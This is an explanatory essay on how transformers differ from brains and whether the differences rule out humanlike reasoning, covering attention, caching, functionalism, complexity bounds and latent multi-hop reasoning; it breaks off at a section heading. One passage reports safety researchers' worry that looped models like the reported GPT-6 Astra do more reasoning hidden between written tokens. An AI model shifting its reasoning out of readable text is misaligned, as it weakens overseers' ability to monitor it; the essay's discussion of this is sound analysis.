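# Transformers and human cognition: how their structures differ and whether the differences rule out humanlike reasoning

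## What does a transformer do to produce one word, and how does a brain differ?

A transformer is a type of artificial neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most of today's large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, descend from that design. These models get their abilities from training, in which a program runs the network over a vast quantity of human writing and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an input, so that it gives more probability to the word that actually came next.

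Millière (2025) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Transformers* that cognitive science did not directly inspire the architecture, and that the name of its central operation, attention, may mislead. Language models now hold conversations, write programs and work through mathematical problems in prose that reads like a person thinking, but whether they reason in humanlike ways is disputed. People who doubt it often cite structural differences, saying that a transformer, unlike a brain, passes signals in one direction, keeps nothing between calls and stops learning. Each of these claims is true on one reading and false on another, so this section first explains the mechanism.

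### One sentence, one token at a time

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Suppose a model has received the words through "apple" and has to produce the next one.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer words break into pieces such as "pre" or "cious", so a finite vocabulary can spell anything. A lookup table then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) reports that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 8,192 numbers in each vector. The operations that follow would otherwise ignore word order, so the original transformer adds to each token's vector a second vector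 that encodes the token's position.

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, and the first is attention, by which the current position takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. Three learned matrices turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at the current position (here "apple") with the key at each position $t$ by taking their dot product, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. It then converts these scores into weights that sum to one and uses the weights to average the values:

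$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

The $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. Suppose "apple" matches its own key with a scaled score of 2, "makes" with 1 and the other four words with 0. The weights are then about 52% for "apple", 19% for "makes" and 7% for each of the rest. Every word contributes something, and the model can use a word from a thousand tokens back as easily as an adjacent one.

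A mask gives every later position a weight of zero. The last position has nothing after it to mask, but at earlier positions the mask ensures that what the network computes at "grandma" cannot depend on "apple". Each layer also computes many of these averages in parallel (64 in Llama 3 70B), so that one can pick up grammatical relations while another picks up relations of meaning. Each average has its own query matrix, but each group of eight shares one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory.

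The second part of a layer, the feedforward part, applies the same operation to each position separately. In the original transformer, it expanded a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and compressed the result back to 512. Attention moves information between positions, and the feedforward part transforms the information at each one. The layer adds each part's output to that part's input instead of replacing it, so the vector accumulates changes as it passes through the layers.

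Every layer repeats this scheme with its own weights. The 2017 translation model had six layers on its input side and six on its output side; Llama 3 70B has 80, and Serret lists 62 for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 60 for DeepSeek V2. The vector at the last position enters the first layer representing little more than "apple". After the last layer, one more matrix converts that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, usually after sharpening or flattening them. For example, if "pie" has a probability of 0.6 and "crumble" 0.3, squaring both sharpens the odds from 2:1 to 4:1.

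If the draw gives "pie", the program appends "pie" to the input and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the repetition is called the generation loop. Phuong and Hutter fit the whole procedure, including training, into fewer than fifty lines of pseudocode.

### The stored intermediate results

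If the network ran this loop literally, it would waste nearly all its work. To produce the thousandth token, it would recompute its vectors for the 999 before it, and because of the mask those vectors would be the same as last time. Practical systems therefore store the keys and values of every position at every layer in a key-value cache, and compute only what the newest token adds. According to Serret, this reduces the work for a text of $N$ tokens from the order of $N^3$ operations to $N^2$. But the cache takes up memory, about 164,000 stored numbers per token for Llama 3 70B, based on the dimensions he lists.

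The text and the weights determine every entry in the cache, so it is not a hidden memory. It does contain results that the text does not display, and the model uses them at every layer when it processes later positions. But if an operator deletes the cache and runs the model over the same text, the model computes the same numbers again, apart from rounding. Two computers with the same weights and the same transcript are therefore in the same state, even if one generated the transcript and the other just received it. The random draw is the only step that the text and weights do not determine, and its outcome becomes part of the text.

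### What the brain has

*The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) describes the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, as densely recurrent. Signals travel upward from the senses, but higher regions also send signals back to lower ones, and neighbouring groups of cells influence each other. Input from the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex, can account for as little as 10 to 15% of the synapses on the cells that receive it. Most of the other synapses carry context from within the cortex, so a stimulus joins activity that was already under way.

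That activity continues when no input comes. *Thinking about thinking*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes waves that travel across the cortex spontaneously and suggests that the brain uses them to recall old memories and rehearse fading ones. Scientists observed these waves long ago, but the function is the essayist's own proposal. Whether or not the waves do this, the brain needs some such upkeep, because working memory, what a person can hold and use at one moment, is small and its contents fade.

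Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, also change throughout life, on several timescales at once. In experiments on slices of cortex, fifty or more precisely timed pairings of activity in two connected cells produce a lasting change in the strength of the connection, while fewer pairings produce one that fades over minutes or hours. Using a brain's network and training it are therefore not clearly separate processes.

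König and Negrello argue that, despite these differences, a cortical column, a small vertical module of cortex, may do something close to what a transformer layer does, with feedback from other regions acting as the query and the signal from the senses as the value. They offer this mapping as a hypothesis and say that cortex does not implement the transformer's equations. Their list of mismatches is better supported than the mapping and more relevant here.

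### Four differences, stated exactly

A transformer applies the same number of layers to every token, and its designers set that number when they build the model. Llama 3 70B uses 80 layers whether it is producing "the" or the answer to a hard sum. A longer prompt adds computation in parallel but no more sequential steps, because each layer works from what the previous layer computed at the current and earlier positions. In a recurrent network, the older design that transformers replaced, the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the input.

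The common contrast between feedforward transformers and recurrent brains holds for a single forward pass. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* draws this contrast, saying that transformers lack recurrent connections and carry no memory of their states from one time step to the next. But generating text feeds each output back in as input, which is recurrence by any ordinary definition. Over a thousand tokens, Llama 3 70B runs 80,000 layers in sequence. This feedback is much narrower than the brain's, because only the chosen token returns to the first layer, and a choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits. The cortex sends back far richer signals, and sends them while the processing is still under way.

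**Access to the whole context.** At every layer, each position can draw directly on all earlier positions in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can attend to when it produces a token. A recurrent network, as Millière explains, has to compress everything it has read into one memory state of fixed size, and loses detail on long texts. A human reader is somewhat like a recurrent network in having a small working memory, but can look back at the page.

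A transformer's access to earlier text does not guarantee that it uses all of that text or remembers it perfectly. Attention produces a weighted average, so giving more weight to one word leaves less for the others. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that this averaging reduces resolution, and they introduced several parallel averages partly to offset the loss. Some models also skip part of the text by design. In some layers of GPT-3, for example, each token draws on only a subset of the context. Whether models with full access still make humanlike memory errors has to be tested, because the architecture alone does not settle it.

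The word "attention" is also confusing, because psychologists use it to mean selecting some information over the rest according to expectation or will. The same Transmitter essay also objects that transformer attention multiplies two patterns of activity together, which is awkward to build from neurons. König and Negrello in effect answer that neuroscientists have long used multiplication to model how cells combine signals, though only in small, specialised models.

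**A model keeps no private state between calls.** Its output on each call depends on its weights, the input text and the random draw. In a chat, the program sends the model the whole conversation so far with every call. Nothing runs between calls. The Transmitter essay gives the example of asking ChatGPT to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, which it could not do without running code to do the waiting.

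From this the essay concludes that transformers lack working memory, and adds that they externalise it in the growing input. The second claim is more accurate than the first. During generation, a model has the transcript and a cache of results from its earlier computations on it. A person rereading old notes recovers only some of their earlier thinking, whereas a model reprocessing its transcript recovers all of its earlier computations exactly. The main difference from a brain is that the model keeps no state beyond what the transcript determines.

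A transformer's weights stay fixed after training, no matter how many questions it answers. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, the training procedure updates the weights after every piece of text, while the generation procedure only reads them.

A transformer can still learn after its initial training. Developers can resume training whenever they like and release the result. A model with frozen weights can also improve at a task from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. The improvement lasts as long as the examples stay in the input.

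### What outsiders know about the strongest models

The description above covers the published design. The companies that build the strongest models of late 2026 publish little about their designs, not even the number of layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on hidden reasoning, puts current frontier models at "probably around 100" layers, but this is a guess, as are its figures for particular closed models.

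Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth". That would make it a looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times within one forward pass. In the Astral Codex Ten essay's example, a four-layer network runs layers 2 and 3 three times, so the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. This gives the network a depth of eight with the weights of only four layers. According to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), Astra's reported design worried safety researchers because a model that does more of its work between written tokens leaves less of it in readable text.

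OpenAI has not confirmed the report, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. The statement also gives Astra's depth only relative to GPT-4's, which OpenAI never released.

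Some open models run their layers more than once per token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192, which is more than twice that of Llama 3 70B, a far larger model. Some designs let the number of loops vary from token to token, up to a set maximum, so the first difference is better described as bounded depth than fixed depth. The other three differences still hold, because the looping happens within a single token's pass and the next pass still starts from the text. Raschka makes the same distinction between looped transformers and older recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one word to the next.

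Most of what researchers can say about the inner workings of transformers therefore comes from open models, which are usually smaller and weaker than the ones people argue about. Whether a finding extends to other models depends on whether it is a proof or a measurement. A proof that no transformer of fixed depth can do a certain task in one pass applies to Astra as much as to Llama, provided there is a limit on how many times Astra loops. A measurement showing that an open model breaks down after a certain number of steps of mental arithmetic is evidence about that model, and a closed model with twice the depth may break down after a different number.

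## Could a machine built differently from a brain still reason as people do?

A difference in structure does not necessarily produce a difference in thought. Two calculators with different chips can do the same arithmetic, and many philosophers believe that minds are similar in this respect. According to their view, functionalism, a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what produces it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. Pain, for example, is defined without reference to neurons, as the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop.

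Hilary Putnam made the best-known argument for functionalism in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, it has two premises: physically different kinds of thing can have the same kind of mental state, and if they can, that mental state is not identical to any one physical kind. One of Putnam's examples was the octopus, which presumably feels pain though its nervous system is very unlike a human's. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences such as economics, whose categories, such as money, take many physical forms. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) disputes that the argument shows physics cannot explain what psychology explains, but that dispute does not affect the question here.

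Much of the intuition that different hardware can support the same reasoning comes from computers. Ned Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* uses the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The gate is usually built from electrical switches, but in another version a cat strains hard enough to open a third mouse's cage only when it sees two mice released. An engineer could swap one gate for the other and the program would run as before, though more slowly. Block holds, however, that matching inputs and outputs make two devices computationally equivalent only if the devices are elementary parts like these. He does not count two multipliers as equivalent if one converts its numbers to binary and back and the other works in decimal throughout, even though they give identical answers.

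The vision researcher David Marr distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system. For a multiplier, the computational level describes what it computes (products), the algorithmic level describes how it stores numbers and the procedure it applies to them, and the implementation level describes its circuits. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, discusses this scheme alongside similar ones from Allen Newell, John Anderson and Zenon Pylyshyn.

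Putnam's argument separates a procedure from the circuits that carry it out, but of the differences between a transformer and a brain, only silicon versus cells is plainly a matter of implementation. A bounded number of layers per token, access to the whole context, no private state between calls and frozen weights all limit which steps a procedure can include and how many can follow one another. They belong to what cognitive scientists call the functional architecture, the built-in operations from which a system composes its procedures. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* treats this as part of the algorithmic level. A functionalist can therefore agree that minds do not need neurons and still think that a transformer has the wrong organisation. Each difference needs separate examination, because some differences in wiring do not change the result. For example, an engineer can copy a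 recurrent network's repeated steps into a stack of separate layers that computes the same numbers.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Judging a machine only by its behaviour, ignoring how it works inside, can also mislead. In the Turing test, a judge who converses by text has to tell a machine from a person, and some people think passing is enough to show intelligence. But Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass without thinking at all.

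Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It then searches again with the longer conversation, repeating this until the hour is up. A programmer thought of every witty remark in advance. Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

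Block allows that a process unlike ours could be intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms, and says that denying them intelligence would be crude chauvinism. He denies that the table is intelligent because of the particular process it uses. He says that the table lacks a "richness" that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he cannot say much more. His argument therefore excludes one kind of machine and provides no test for the others.

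Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the lookup-table machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. Stuart Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) holds that no memorizing machine could pass the Turing test. The size of the table required supports Shieber's view for real machines. The judge may type anything, including nonsense, so the table needs a reply to every possible opening. With Llama 3's vocabulary there are over $10^{81}$ openings of sixteen tokens, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block grants that the machine is only logically possible, but says that this is enough to refute a definition of intelligence.

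The same arithmetic shows that a language model is not such a table. Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion weights, and the number of possible three-token prompts is about thirty thousand times larger. The model has to use procedures that each cover many inputs. The arithmetic doesn't settle what those procedures are, or whether they rely more on general principles or on remembered fragments of text. Block's other example better illustrates this worry. A man named Jones plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other, so his brilliant chess is no evidence of his own ability. A model trained on human writing may also echo its sources to some degree, although no one supplies it with answers when it meets a new problem.

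### Two ways to multiply 17 by 24

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn argued that a model of thinking should match people's behaviour and also go through the same steps as they do, at the level of the program. Predicting what people do is not enough, because such a prediction may have nothing to do with psychology. Pylyshyn's example, in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), is the prediction that people who fall off a building accelerate at roughly 10 metres per second every second.

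Two systems can be alike in three increasingly strict ways. They are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are complexity-equivalent if the same problems are also easy or hard for both. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, they reach their outputs by the same steps.

Suppose one machine multiplies 17 by 24 by adding 17 to zero 24 times. Another uses the method children learn at school, adding 17 × 4 = 68 to 17 × 20 = 340. Both get 408, and every other product, right, so they are weakly equivalent. But the adding machine needs 24 rounds for 17 × 24 and 99 for 17 × 99, while the school method takes four single-digit products for each. For 117 × 24, the adding machine needs only 24 rounds again, but the school method needs six products. So 17 × 99 is harder than 117 × 24 for the adding machine and easier for the school method. An observer could tell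 the machines apart without looking inside by comparing how each one's times vary across problems. Raw speed wouldn't be enough, because it also depends on the hardware.

A third machine uses the school method but works out 340 before 68. It needs the same number of products as the second machine on every problem, so timing them would not tell them apart. Someone who stopped both halfway would find 68 in the second machine and 340 in the third. The two machines are therefore complexity-equivalent but not strongly equivalent.

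Finding the same problems difficult is therefore evidence, but not proof, of using the same steps. Pylyshyn (1979) made this objection himself in the dispute about mental images. The further people would have to rotate one picture to match another, the longer they take to judge whether both show the same object, and some psychologists concluded that people rotate a picture-like image in their minds. Pylyshyn replied that one could easily devise a model that produced the same response times using descriptions instead of images. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that no such evidence, whether response times or people's own reports, can favour one computational model over another unless the states in the model correspond to types of brain state. On that view, psychologists must also study the brain to find out which procedure people use.

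If that is right, the evidence about people is the weaker side of the comparison. Researchers can read and alter every number inside an open transformer, but they can't do the same with a person. People also use different methods. To multiply 17 × 24, some would take 17 × 25 = 425 and subtract 17 to get 408, which is neither of the methods above. "Reasons as people do" can therefore hardly mean following one fixed sequence of steps. A fair standard would be whether a model's procedures fall within the range that people use.

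### Does thought need parts that a network lacks?

Some critics think this comparison is unnecessary because the architecture already rules out humanlike thought. The classic example is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized the neural networks of the 1980s, known as connectionist models. They claimed that thoughts have combinatorial structure, meaning that a thinker composes them from reusable parts according to rules, much as a speaker composes sentences. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. A system that stores "Ann", "Bob" and "loves" as parts and has a rule for combining them can automatically form both thoughts. But one could train a connectionist network to represent the first thought and not the second, so if it can represent both, its architecture does not explain why. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed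 that a network might implement a system of parts and rules, but then the rules would explain the ability to think both thoughts.

One reply is that training can supply abilities that the architecture does not guarantee. *Is human compositionality meta-learned?* (Russin, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) builds on work in which a network learns from many small tasks instead of one large one. In an experiment it cites, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a long series of miniature languages whose words changed meaning from task to task. Memorising any one meaning was useless, so the slow adjustment of the weights (the outer loop) favoured a network that could learn new words from a few examples in its input and combine them. The compositional behaviour comes from this in-context learning (the inner loop).

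This answers the claim that networks cannot generalise in the required way. It may not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why a thinker must have this ability, because training produces it only if the tasks demand it. Russin and colleagues suggest that people may acquire compositionality in the same way. If so, human architecture does not guarantee it either, and people and networks do not differ in this respect. Their short commentary offers a hypothesis and predictions that would test it, so the claim about people remains a proposal.

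Transformers also have attention, an operation that the networks of 1988 mostly lacked. The philosopher Fintan Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a relation between two stored items represents something only if the system has an operation that uses the relation. Attention uses such relations when it compares queries with keys, and a recurrent network has no comparable step. Mallory expects a transformer to contain several formats of representation at once, as the nervous system appears to.

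### The claim that transformers are limited to lists

Colin Klein's *What do Language Models Model?* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. For Klein, a format depends on what a system can do to the items it stores and what those operations leave unchanged. A set has no order, a list is linear because its items are ordered, and a tree or graph is supralinear because one item can link to several others. He argues that human language needs supralinear formats and that transformers support at most linear ones, so transformers do not process language as people do. He posted the paper in August 2025 as a draft he was not entirely happy with, though he stood by the general argument. No published reply seems to have appeared, so the evidence for and against his premises comes from work on other questions.

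Klein infers the limit on transformers from what stays constant in them when the input changes. Without the mask and the position information, shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way, so the layers treat the vectors as an unordered collection. With the mask, later words cannot affect the results at earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, and only the later words settle which. Building a syntactic tree seems to require attaching those later words to "fish", but the network cannot go back and revise its result at that position.

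The network may not need to change what it recorded at "fish", because it can record at "giant" that "fish" was a noun, and its prediction of the next word depends on what the last position has gathered. Klein concedes that a tree could survive in this form if each later position carried information about the whole structure so far. He says his argument is not "entirely knockdown", since it rests on his seeing no obvious way for transformers to do this.

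*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers that explicitly represent nested grammatical structure, up to a limited depth, as directions in their internal vectors. Trained networks show something similar. In 2025 experiments that the paper cites, Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on artificial languages with phrases inside phrases. A simple classifier could then identify the phrase types from the vectors in the final layer, although those labels never occur in the text. The 2026 construction proves only that suitable weights exist, and how ordinary training would arrive at such compact representations is still an open question.

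Klein could also accept all of this, because he distinguishes representing a structure from having a structured format. A picture of a graph represents the graph, but a program can't operate on the picture as a graph. Similarly, a classifier that finds phrase types in the vectors shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it as a tree. That is a good objection to the probing evidence, but it turns Klein's architectural claim into an empirical one about what trained models do with their vectors. A linear store also does not prevent tree-shaped processing. A computer's memory is a numbered list of slots, and programs build trees in it by storing the address of one slot in another. Klein accepts that systems can derive richer formats from simpler ones, and attention, which picks out positions by their content, could do the linking.

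The mask also restricts a transformer less than it appears to. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adapts a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a masked transformer can reproduce the results of an unmasked one if it gets enough filler tokens after the input. Each block of filler is as long as the input and computes one layer of the unmasked network from the block before it, so every input token gets a later copy that can use information from the whole input. Eight tokens and 80 layers take about 640 positions. Models do not normally get such filler, but the proof shows that the mask limits what a network can compute within a given number of positions and does not permanently confine it to lists.

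People also encounter words in order. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found that models with a mask that hides later words predict brain activity during language tasks significantly better than models that can see those words. This correlation cannot establish what format the brain uses, but it is some evidence against treating the mask as a sign of un-humanlike processing.

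Klein's premise that people use trees is more secure, though its most famous support is weaker than it seems. Chomsky's 1956 argument against models that step from word to word concerned sentences of unlimited length. Klein himself notes that a transformer only handles finite strings, for which a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states, is in principle enough. People only handle finite strings too, so the case that they use trees has to rest on psychological evidence and on efficiency. Klein appeals to both, saying that evolution rewards doing more with less. A network with a limited number of weights, trained on far more text than it can memorise, is under a similar pressure to be efficient.

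Klein's positive proposal does not depend on the strict limit. He suggests that a transformer works out the states of some automaton that could have produced its training text, often by a shortcut. For example, if an automaton goes to state A whenever it reads 0 and to state B whenever it reads 1, a parallel machine can fill in every state at once instead of running the automaton symbol by symbol. Klein compares people and language models to butterflies and honey possums, which both have long tongues because they feed on nectar, not because they inherited them from a common ancestor. In the terms above, people and language models would be close to weakly equivalent over much ordinary text, but not strongly equivalent. That could be true even if transformers build trees.

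*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) takes the more moderate position that current models only partly meet the conditions for explaining how people actually handle language. They have considerable grammatical competence, and the objection that they need far more text than a child hears has weakened because some models trained on 100 million words or fewer performed comparably to much larger ones on tests of grammar and understanding.

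### What to ask of each difference

Functionalism and the two arguments from architecture don't settle in advance whether a machine built differently from a brain could reason as people do. Each difference between transformers and brains raises three questions that require evidence.

1. Does it forbid an ability? If a transformer cannot compute some function that people can, even weak equivalence fails. A mathematical proof can establish this, provided that its assumptions match the way people use the model, including whether it may write intermediate steps.
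2. Does it change what is hard? Here researchers compare errors and the amount of work across many problems, as with the stopwatch and the multipliers. The number of tokens that a model writes before answering can stand in for response time.
3. Does it change the steps? Matching answers and matching difficulty both leave this open, so researchers have to look at intermediate states and, better, alter them to see whether the answer changes.

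A language model can give the right answer without working through a problem as a person would. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* describes research on how these models keep track of a changing situation. Researchers found two procedures inside the models, neither of which follows the changes one after another. One combines neighbouring changes into groups and then combines the groups, which can still produce the right answer.

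## How much can a transformer work out before it writes anything?

The grouping procedure that the MIT researchers found suits a transformer because it needs few sequential steps. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups 1,024 times. A person would follow the ball through one swap after another. An 80-layer transformer that applied one swap per layer would get through only 80 of them. It could instead merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement of the cups, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at the same time, which leaves 512 rearrangements. Another round leaves 256, and after ten rounds a single rearrangement remains, which shows where the ball ended up.

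A forward pass can therefore do a lot of computation, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Extra chips or longer vectors let a model do more within a layer, but neither adds layers. How much this matters for reasoning depends on how many problems allow shortcuts like merging swaps, and on whether models learn those shortcuts in training.

### What the proofs rule out

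Computer scientists make the bound precise with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes 0s and 1s as input and outputs a single 0 or 1. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is how long the circuit takes if gates on separate paths work in parallel.

TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve. The depth stays the same however long the input is, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1, so a single gate with $k$ set to 501 can decide a majority vote among 1,001 people. Circuits with the same limits on depth and size but only AND, OR and NOT gates define a smaller class, AC⁰, and provably cannot decide such votes for every number of voters.

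Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This is realistic because 11 bits are enough to number every position in GPT-3's 2,048-token input, and real models use 16 or 32. Earlier proofs had assumed infinite precision to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, showed that the bound holds even at precisions far beyond what is practical.

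Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how such proofs work. For each operation in a layer, one builds a small circuit that does the same thing. Attention averages many numbers, which requires threshold gates, so the class is TC⁰ and not AC⁰. Connecting the circuits for successive layers gives a combined circuit of constant depth, because the number of layers is constant.

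This theorem is proved outright, but most of the consequences people draw from it depend on unproven conjectures. Showing that a transformer cannot solve a problem also requires showing that the problem lies outside TC⁰, and for many interesting problems nobody has done that. Nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Complexity theorists believe that it does not. If they are right, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations, or always tell whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent. Similar conjectures underlie the claims that it cannot track every kind of changing state or tell whether two points in an arbitrary network are connected.

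The proofs also concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may solve such problems easily when the input is short. The theorem covers a single pass, so it does not apply to a model that can write intermediate steps and read them back.

They attribute the limit to how much of a transformer's computation can run in parallel, which is also what makes transformers efficient to train. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will face similar limits.

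### How far a modest number of layers goes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) returned to the question three years later in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, where they asked how many layers a transformer needs for an input of a given length. They studied two problems that a constant number of layers probably cannot solve in general.

One is recognising regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a finite automaton can sort into members and non-members. Following the ball under the cups is a problem of this kind, because the cups have only 120 possible arrangements. The merging trick works because two successive changes always amount to a single change, whatever came before them. Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that uses four layers for each round of merging and five more for the rest, so a string of $n$ symbols takes

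$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. The 1,024 swaps take 45. With 32 layers, as in many smaller models, there is room for six rounds, or 64 symbols, and with 80 layers for eighteen rounds, or about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which are the results if one does not round up to whole rounds.)

The other problem is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path leads from one point to another, given a set of points and the links between them. Multi-step deduction often has this form. If A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, you can tell that A implies D by finding the path from A to D. The network again uses doubling. It first records which pairs of points have a direct link, then finds the pairs joined by a path of at most two links by checking whether some midpoint connects them, then at most four links, then at most eight. This takes $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil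 + 18$ layers for $n$ points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion.

That last number is less impressive than it looks, because the construction also needs $n^3$ filler tokens to check the midpoints. That is about two million tokens for 128 points, and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion points. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, avoid the filler by having the transformer imitate algorithms for many computers that exchange messages. Their version still needs only logarithmic depth, but its vectors must get longer as the input grows. They also argue that fewer layers would not be enough, assuming a widely used conjecture that such computers need about $\log N$ rounds of messages to tell one ring of $N$ points from two rings of half the size.

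Sanford and colleagues also studied chains of references. In their task, each item in a sequence refers back to an earlier one, and the network has to find the item reached by following $k$ references. They proved that an efficient transformer needs a number of layers proportional to $\log k$, and that this many is enough. Recurrent networks cannot solve the task at a reasonable size.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ when it is made wider with longer vectors or given filler tokens, unless the vector length or the number of tokens grows faster than any fixed power of the input length. But 80 layers leave a lot of room for problems of the length people reason about, so the theorems alone rule out very little there. The tighter limits come from what transformers learn in training.

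### A solution that exists and a solution that training finds

In these constructions the researchers choose the weights. In practice the weights come from training, which may never arrive at the same solution.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on a harder version of the cups. Each input was a sequence of shuffles of five objects, and the model had to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Their fitted line implies about 23 shuffles for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Widening a six-layer network from vectors of 128 numbers to 1,024 increased its limit only from about 9 shuffles to about 30. The trained networks needed 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the length, close to the four in the construction. So training can find a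 solution about as good as the constructed one, at least when a network sees 100 million examples of that one task and nothing else.

The results for connectivity are more mixed. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that transformers learn the real algorithm only when trained on the right data, and otherwise learn a heuristic. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learned connectivity well on simple grids but struggled with higher-dimensional grids and with graphs made of many separate chains. Allen-Zhu (2026) argues more generally in *Physics of Language Models* that it is easy to show a solution exists, and that what matters is whether a model can learn it.

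A language model learns to predict ordinary text, with no special training on shuffles or graphs. The question is how much serial computation it learns in the process.

### One question, two lookups

To answer the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. If it has to answer at once, with no written steps, it must do both lookups inside one forward pass. Researchers call this kind of question a two-hop question, and 86 the bridge.

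A model could plausibly do this in three steps. First, attention gathers "Tesla", "age" and "died" into one vector at the last position of the question. Then a feedforward part in the middle layers, whose weights store facts about Tesla, adds a representation of 86 to that vector. Finally, the vector, together with "atomic number", matches what the model has stored about the periodic table, and a later layer adds "radon".

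A model may know two facts and still fail to combine them in a single pass if the second fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the case of a first fact stored in layer 20 and a second in layer 10. At layer 10, the model has not yet worked out that Tesla died at 86, so it cannot look up the element with that atomic number. By layer 20 it has the 86, but the pass has already gone through layer 10. If the model had written "86" first, the next pass would have started from layer 1 with the number in its input.

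A model can partly get around this by storing the same fact in several layers. A looped transformer would run layer 10 again with the 86 available.

### Tests of two and three hops

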